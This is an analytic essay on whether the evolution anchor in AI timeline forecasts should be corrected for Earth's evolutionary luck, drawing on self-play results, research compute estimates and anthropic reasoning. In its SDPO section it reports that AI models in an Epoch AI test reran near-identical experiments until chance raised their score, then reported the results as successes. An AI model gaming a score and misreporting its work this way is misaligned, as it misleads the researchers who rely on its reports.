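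We can put a rough upper limit on how much of the missing computation was human thought. About 100 billion people have ever lived. At 10^24 FLOP each, Cotra's figure for a brain's first 32 years, all their thinking comes to about 10^35 FLOP. This is 100 million times what GPT-6 Astra's training used, but only a millionth of the evolution anchor. Most of that thinking never influenced anything in writing. The estimate leaves out the computation needed to find a brain that can think, speak and write, which could be enormous if evolution was lucky.

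The compute used to train a language model doesn't include the work of producing its training text. This omission doesn't matter to designers on Earth, who already have the text. But we can't use training compute to work out how hard it would be to find intelligence without any examples.

Human writing supplied the examples, but designers still had to find a system that could learn from them. No other animal can learn algebra from a textbook, and neither can most possible computer programs. The success of language models is evidence that human researchers could find at least one kind of system that learns from text.

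That learner may still lack something that evolution produced. A person who hears or reads 20,000 words a day for 30 years takes in about 200 million words, whereas developers train large language models on trillions. Perhaps evolution produced by luck a way to learn a great deal from few examples, and engineers have made up for its absence with more data. Such a system could do very well on subjects that people have written about extensively but badly on subjects with little training data. Developers might then not notice what was missing while the system was copying human work, until it had to do something new.

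### Learning without human examples

Systems that learn by playing against themselves are a cleaner test because they can do without human examples. In 2017, DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero only the rules of Go. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. That version was first trained on human games. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard sequences that Go players had developed over centuries, and later replaced some of them with others. Its training used something like 10^23 FLOP.

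AlphaStar is a less clean example than Cotra's comparison might suggest, because it first learned by imitating human players and then improved by playing against copies of itself.

Simulated worlds can also produce skills that nobody has demonstrated to the agents. In 2019, OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned rewards for staying out of sight and seekers for spotting them, but neither earned rewards for using tools. Over many millions of games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place before the seekers could use them.

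Both projects had advantages that a search for general intelligence may lack. The designers chose the networks, the simulations took little compute to run, and every game had a clear result. Self-play also provides something like the graded rewards that help other searches, because a copy of the player is always an opponent of about the right strength. A beginner can win some games against another beginner, and as the player improves, so does its opponent.

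AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, and the hide-and-seek agents could only act in their simulated world. Both show that a learner can reach a high level without starting from human knowledge when the task is narrow and easy to score. They are much weaker evidence that the same approach could produce language, science or general reasoning from scratch with a similar amount of compute.

OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra's performance partly to pre-training, in which a model learns to predict existing material, and partly to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its examples, but in this case the model had already learned from a large amount of human writing. Astra's near-perfect score on unfamiliar games therefore shows that it can handle new problems, but not that a system could have learned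 to do so without human writing.

### The computation behind the research

The training figures also leave out the search for a design that was worth training. Some of that search took place in researchers' brains. Suppose that 100,000 researchers worked for ten years, and that each brain performed 10^15 FLOP per second, day and night:

100,000 brains × 3.2 × 10^8 seconds × 10^15 FLOP per second ≈ 3 × 10^28 FLOP

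This is about 30 times the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra, but 3 trillion times less than the evolution anchor. At the same rate, about 300 billion researchers would have to work ten times as long to perform 10^36 FLOP, which is only 0.001% of the anchor.

Computers did the rest of the search. Epoch AI separates developers' spending on research computing, which includes experiments and abandoned models, from their spending on the final training runs of released models. If the experiments and abandoned models used 100 times as much compute as GPT-6 Astra's final run, the total would be about 10^29 FLOP.

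AI agents now also contribute to the search, so the compute they use should be counted. METR examined how much they speed up research at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

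Counting all the computing a company buys, including what it uses to serve customers, avoids missing any of these costs. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. At an assumed $2 an hour to rent a chip that performs 10^15 FLOP per second, a year of spending at that rate would buy about 7 × 10^28 FLOP. Ten companies spending this much for ten years would buy 7 × 10^30 FLOP, which is 10 orders of magnitude below the anchor.

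These totals include researchers' thinking but not the evolution that produced the researchers. Designers don't have to repeat that evolution, but because humans had already evolved, an existing form of general intelligence has guided the whole search.

### When a single discovery is hard to make

The small amount of compute used so far does not guarantee that the next necessary idea will be easy to find. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether AI can rediscover something people have already found. The test used SDPO, a recent training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, to invent a technique that would improve on an earlier baseline. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time for experiments and no internet access.

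GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, and Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. By a more generous assessment, Sol achieved 35%, but its technique slowed training, and most of what worked seemed to come from existing methods. When the models stopped making progress, they reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then reported the results as successes.

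The SDPO paper was probably in GPT-6 Astra's training data, and the model got the best score of any by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several experiments with disappointing results. Neither model fully matched the original result, so having the right idea was only part of the difficulty.

The test may make human researchers look more reliable than they are. Epoch AI chose SDPO because it had worked, while other teams were presumably trying ideas that failed. A typical team with the same budget might also have found nothing comparable. Using a published success to judge how easily people make discoveries introduces a smaller version of the selection bias in using Earth's history to judge how easily intelligence evolves.

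A discovery can be expensive for a laboratory and still use negligible compute compared with the anchor. On chips that perform 10^15 FLOP per second, 3,000 hours is at most about 10^22 FLOP, so a search a million times larger would use at most about 10^28 FLOP. But more compute might not have helped these models, because they were already using some of their compute to get high scores by chance.

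Open-ended research seems harder for AI than improving a score. Many evaluations have found that agents can make progress when success is easy to verify, but *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* presents two case studies in which the goal was less clear. Agents worked for six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers, with thousands of dollars of computing. They completed all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The sample is small and the models are already out of date, but the results fit the idea that a search becomes much harder when nobody can write a test for partial success.

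### Do new ideas need large experiments?

The compute needed for each discovery also depends on the size of the smallest experiment that can reveal a good idea. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for Epoch AI, Josephson (2025) calls an advance compute-dependent if it helps large models but has little effect on small ones, or even harms them. Researchers could easily reject such an idea after testing it only on small models.

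Josephson's team reviewed the history of language models and tested several advances on a small version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. They measured how much more compute a model would need to perform equally well without each advance. LayerNorm, RoPE and FlashAttention, which also help small models, together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, reduced it by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale. Josephson estimates that advances whose benefit depends on the amount of compute used account for perhaps 99% of the total gain, nearly all of it from the transformer and designs derived from it.

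Large gains are possible on limited hardware. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million GPU-hours, about an eleventh of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, and on less powerful chips. But Josephson points out that V3's most important improvements work best at large scale.

The evidence for compute-dependence is suggestive at most. The team ran its experiments at only one small scale and relied on published work for the rest. It also measured how well models predict text rather than how well they perform tasks, and it left out the later stages of training. Tom Davidson, who studies the pace of AI progress, objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson replies that the experiments leading developers call small now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which may be enough to reveal a compute-dependent advance.

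The transformer supports Davidson's objection. In 2017, its inventors showed that it translated better than earlier systems after training with about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly what GPT-1 used a year later. Its full value became clear only in much larger models, but a fairly small experiment was enough to show it was worth pursuing.

Even without such early signs, researchers would need an enormous number of attempts to use as much compute as evolution. If they could judge an idea only by training a model as large as GPT-6 Astra, 1,000 attempts would use 10^30 FLOP. That would be ruinously expensive for any company today, but reaching 10^41 FLOP would take 100 trillion attempts.

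## How large a multiplier should a forecaster apply?

To correct the evolution anchor for luck, a forecaster has to answer four questions, each of which assumes a yes to the one before:

1. Was Earth lucky?
2. Did the luck produce something that AI needs?
3. Is that thing hard for any search to find, and not only for natural selection?
4. Would designers be unable to recognise success until the whole thing worked?

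The anchor needs a very large correction only if all four answers are yes, and the chance of that is the product of the four probabilities. The last three depend on biology and how searches work. The chance that Earth was lucky also depends on what people can infer from their own existence, which is an unsettled question in philosophy.

### Two rules for reasoning from your own existence

Shulman and Bostrom compare the two leading rules. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random member of a reference class, which is some class of observers such as all humans or all intelligent beings. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist, so you multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers it puts in your situation.

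Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room and knows how the experiment works. If you find that your room is one of the first ten, how likely is it that the coin landed heads?

Under SSA, heads and tails start out equally likely, because everyone is in a room either way. Everyone has a room number from 1 to 10 if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people do if it landed tails. Having such a number therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, a probability of 100/101, or about 99%.

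Under SIA, tails starts out 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Your room number then favours heads by the same factor of 100. The two factors cancel, so you should end up at even odds.

Shulman illustrates the reasoning behind SIA with a radio show that tosses a coin and phones one random number if it lands heads, or 100 if tails. Someone who gets a call has good reason to think the coin landed tails. SIA treats existing like getting a call, although the analogy is imperfect because people who don't get a call still exist to notice.

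### What the rules imply about Earth's luck

Shulman and Bostrom's easy scenario, Non-hard Intelligence, has about 10^1000 times as many observers like us as Hard Intelligence, so SIA favours it by the same factor. Even if all other evidence favoured the hard scenario by a trillion trillion to one, a follower of SIA should still risk ten billion dollars to win a cent by betting that intelligence is not that hard to evolve.

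SIA is compatible with Earth having had some luck. If intelligence evolved quickly and reliably, most civilisations would appear earlier in their planets' history than humans did, and aliens might have colonised Earth first. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than one case per solar system. SIA also makes the absence of visible aliens weaker evidence that evolution was lucky, because it favours explanations that leave room for many civilisations like ours, such as interstellar travel being practically impossible.

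SSA gives a very different answer. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, all of its members live on planets where evolution succeeded, in both scenarios, so their existence favours neither. They can still learn from traits that observers don't need. Suppose echolocation evolves either on 1% of planets with observers or on all of them. Finding bats on Earth multiplies the odds of the second possibility over the first by 100.

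The dates of evolutionary steps and the intelligence of other animals also count as evidence under SSA. But Shulman judges that this evidence is not extreme in either direction, so the conclusion depends heavily on how likely a person thought each scenario was beforehand.

### Why neither rule is safe to rely on

The main objection to SIA is that it can settle scientific questions before anyone tests them. In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković imagine physicists choosing between two theories that fit the evidence equally well. Both describe a universe of the same enormous size, but observers are a trillion times more common under one theory. As the physicists prepare an experiment to decide between them, a philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already favours the theory with more observers by a trillion to one.

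The physicists run the experiment anyway, and it supports the other theory, with a one-in-a-million chance that the result is misleading. The philosopher still thinks the theory with more observers is about a million times as likely, and bets on it again. Bostrom and Ćirković think this shows that SIA is wrong. The case closely parallels the question about evolution, where SIA nearly rules out extreme luck before anyone examines the fossil evidence.

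SSA has its own strange consequences, and the best known is the doomsday argument. About 100 billion people have lived so far. If humanity ends soon, everyone who ever lives will be among roughly the first 100 billion. If there will eventually be 100 quadrillion people, only one in a million will be in that group. Under SSA, our early position therefore favors an early end by a factor of a million.

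*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (2024) argues that every rule except SIA leads to this conclusion and to stranger ones. In one example, originally Bostrom's, Adam and Eve are the only people alive. They firmly intend to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave, and a child would lead to billions of descendants. Under such a rule, being the first two people out of billions would be so surprising that Adam should confidently expect the deer.

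Bostrom and Ćirković reply that people can reject SIA and still avoid the doomsday argument by letting the reference class depend on what a person knows at the time. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* objects that narrowing the class this way ignores ordinary reasoning about evidence.

The choice of class matters for evolution too. If the class included every animal instead of only intelligent beings, SSA would also favour the easy scenario, because almost all animals in the hard scenario live on planets without people.

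There may also be no correct rule of this kind. Adlam (2024) argues in *Against Self-Location* that rationality never dictates how to assign purely self-locating probabilities, meaning probabilities about which observer you are when you already know what the world is like.

A forecaster who can't decide between the rules can work out the answer under each and average the results. With equal weights, the probability of extreme luck would be roughly half what it is under SSA. The forecaster would have to be almost certain of SIA to make that probability negligible.

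### Putting numbers on the four questions

The invented numbers below show how the answers combine. They start from an 80% chance that Earth was lucky, which someone might assign if they follow SSA and find the case for hard steps fairly convincing.

| Question | Chance of yes, given yes to the earlier ones | Chance of yes to every question so far | Correction if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
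| Was Earth lucky? | 80% | 80% | None |
| Did the luck produce something AI needs? | 50% | 40% | None |
| Is it hard for any search? | 50% | 20% | Half an order of magnitude |
| Is success impossible to recognise midway? | 25% | 5% | 6 orders of magnitude |

If all four answers are yes, the correction is 20 orders of magnitude. Overall, there is a 60% chance of no correction, a 20% chance of half an order of magnitude (a factor of about three), a 15% chance of six orders of magnitude, and a 5% chance of 20. Six is the largest correction for luck that Ahuja and Schmidt recorded, and Erdil's formula gives 20 when all the luck lies in a single hard step.

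There are several ways to summarise this distribution, and they give very different results:

- The median correction is zero, because more than half of the probability is on no correction. The anchor stays at 10^41 FLOP.
- The average correction is 2 orders of magnitude (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 6 + 0.05 × 20), which raises the anchor to 10^43 FLOP.
- The arithmetic mean of the multipliers is about 5 × 10^18, which raises the anchor to 5 × 10^59 FLOP.

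The 5% case accounts for nearly all of the arithmetic mean, contributing 5 × 10^18. The case with a correction of six orders of magnitude contributes 150,000, and the other two contribute about one each. If the worst case needed a correction of 40 orders of magnitude instead of 20, the mean multiplier would rise to 5 × 10^38, the average correction would rise from 2 to 3 orders of magnitude, and the median correction would still be zero.

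SIA would remove most of this disagreement. Suppose the number of observers differs across the four cases only because of the luck that designers have to repeat, so that a correction of 10^6 means a millionth as many civilisations. SIA then divides the probability of each case by its multiplier. The chance of no correction rises to about 90%, the chance of a 10^6 correction falls to about one in four million, and the mean multiplier falls to 1.5. If a forecaster gives SSA and SIA equal weight, the worst case still has a probability of 2.5%, so the mean multiplier is about 2.5 × 10^18.

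### Which summary should a forecaster use?

The median is a reasonable single best guess at the compute needed, but it doesn't indicate how much the worst case could require.

The arithmetic mean is the expected compute use of a developer committed to supplying whatever the search needs. No one could supply 10^61 FLOP, and a real developer would give up or try another method long before then, so the mean is a poor guide to how much compute anyone will use.

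A forecast of dates needs the whole distribution. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, has been growing about 10.7-fold a year, so each order of magnitude takes about a year. The forecaster should therefore expect a 60% chance of no delay to the evolution anchor's date, a 20% chance of a delay of about six months, a 15% chance of about six years, and a 5% chance of about 19 years. The longest delay would probably be even longer, because growth this fast is unlikely to last. Applying only the average correction would give a two-year delay, which doesn't occur in any of the four cases.

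An upper bound depends on the tail of the distribution. In this example, 10^41 FLOP is enough in only 60% of cases. Covering 95% of cases takes 10^47 FLOP, and covering 99% takes 10^61. Someone who calls the anchor an upper bound should therefore say how confident they are that the bound will hold.

### How much did evolution waste?

These corrections all raise the anchor, but there are reasons to lower it. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that it often works against intelligence. Better brains can use more energy and take longer to mature. Where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from an ability to learn. Anything that slows the spread of one improvement also delays later ones that build on it.

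Designers can save compute on each trial as well. Shulman and Bostrom think a good test of an organism's ability could take far fewer operations than simulating its brain for a lifetime. Designers could also use smaller populations and a less noisy test than survival, as Cotra suggested.

The table subtracts each of Shulman and Bostrom's three possible savings, 5, 10 and 25 orders of magnitude, from the example above:

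| Saving (orders of magnitude) | Median total (FLOP) | Enough in 95% of cases (FLOP) | Worst case (FLOP) | Chance of needing more than 10^41 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^41 | 10^47 | 10^61 | 40% |
| 5 | 10^36 | 10^42 | 10^56 | 20% |
| 10 | 10^31 | 10^37 | 10^51 | 5% |
| 25 | 10^16 | 10^22 | 10^36 | 0% |

A saving of 5 orders of magnitude is more than twice the average correction for luck. With that saving, 10^41 FLOP would again be a limit with an 80% chance of holding.

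The largest saving, 25 orders of magnitude, is hard to believe when applied to Cotra's figure. It would lower the median to 10^16 FLOP, which is what one human brain performs in ten seconds. Training GPT-1 took over 1,000 times more. Shulman and Bostrom were discussing their own totals, which run up to 3 × 10^51 FLOP. The same saving would reduce that upper figure to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the compute used in the largest training runs today.

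The amount subtracted should also vary from case to case. In the worst case, only complete success produces a signal, so there is no partial progress for cleaner tests to measure or better-aimed selection to reward. Designers could still save compute by making each trial smaller, but they would lose most of the advantage of guiding the search. The savings are therefore probably smallest in such cases, where they would matter most to the forecast.

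Cotra's estimate already leaves some room for error. She thought there were fairly simple ways to improve on evolution but did not lower the anchor to reflect them. One reason was that she might have undercounted evolution's computation, for example by leaving out the precursors of neurons. She called this a fudge. A forecaster who starts from her distribution and adds a correction for luck should therefore also subtract something for evolution's waste, or the result will be too high.

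A forecaster can also allow for the waste by giving the anchor less weight. Ahuja and Schmidt report that one critic, Marius Hobbhahn, would cut its weight to 3% because evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient.

### How far does the forecast move?

Correcting the anchor for luck barely changes a forecast in which it has 10% of the weight. An average correction of 2 orders of magnitude raises the weighted average of all the anchors by 0.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.6.

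According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra's report gave a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and an almost 80% chance by 2100. Suppose a correction of six orders of magnitude or more would put the evolution anchor out of reach this century. In the example, a correction that large has a 20% chance of being needed. Since the anchor has 10% of the weight, this possibility lowers the chance of transformative AI by 2100 by at most 2 percentage points.

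The 2052 date would hardly move. Cotra gave 35% of the weight to the three anchors that need the least compute, and 30% to the next one, which centres on 3 × 10^34 FLOP. The median of her distribution is therefore near that anchor, far below 10^41 FLOP, so raising the evolution anchor makes little difference to it.

This calculation assumes that luck affects only the evolution anchor. But if evolution found a component that is nearly impossible to find by any method, larger neural networks might fail for the same reason, and all the anchors would be too low. Cotra's weights allow for something like this, since they leave a 10% chance that none of her anchors would be enough, and she thought 25% would be defensible. The 5% worst case in the example fits within that allowance, so a forecaster who adds it on top may be counting the same risk twice.

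Sempere reached a similar conclusion about a different objection, that the evolutionary anchor omits the compute needed to simulate an environment. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, he suggested that readers should change their beliefs by about 0.1% if they don't much care about the anchor, about 10% if they shift all of its weight to much longer timelines, and possibly much more if they rely mainly on the anchor.

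Other errors in the forecast mattered far more. Cotra's model assumed effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew about 10.7-fold. Over ten years, that difference compounds to almost 5 orders of magnitude, and it affects the date for every anchor. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that putting the newer figures into a later version of the model moved its median date from 2043 to 2030.

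The correction could matter more to someone who has no other evidence. Suppose a forecaster knows only that the compute needed lies somewhere between what is affordable today and a limit 20 orders of magnitude higher. If the forecaster spreads the probability evenly, each order of magnitude has a 5% chance of being the one where AI succeeds. If the limit is 40 orders of magnitude higher instead, each has a 2.5% chance, and the chance of success within the next four orders of magnitude falls from 20% to 10%.

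But doubling the range is the worst of the example's four cases, and it has only a 5% probability. Averaged over all four cases, the chance per order of magnitude falls from 5% to about 4.7%.

There is also a good argument against letting the limit affect the forecast this much. The limit comes from one very slow method, and the compute needed to simulate evolution doesn't affect how fast neural networks improve. One could reply that even a very slow method shows that a problem is solvable, and that its running time is often a useful clue to how long better methods will take. This is a reasonable defence of the even spread as a starting point, but direct evidence should quickly replace it. In 2023, Ahuja and Schmidt made this point about Cotra's whole report, when they judged that forecasters could rely more on trends in AI itself and less on a starting estimate from biology.
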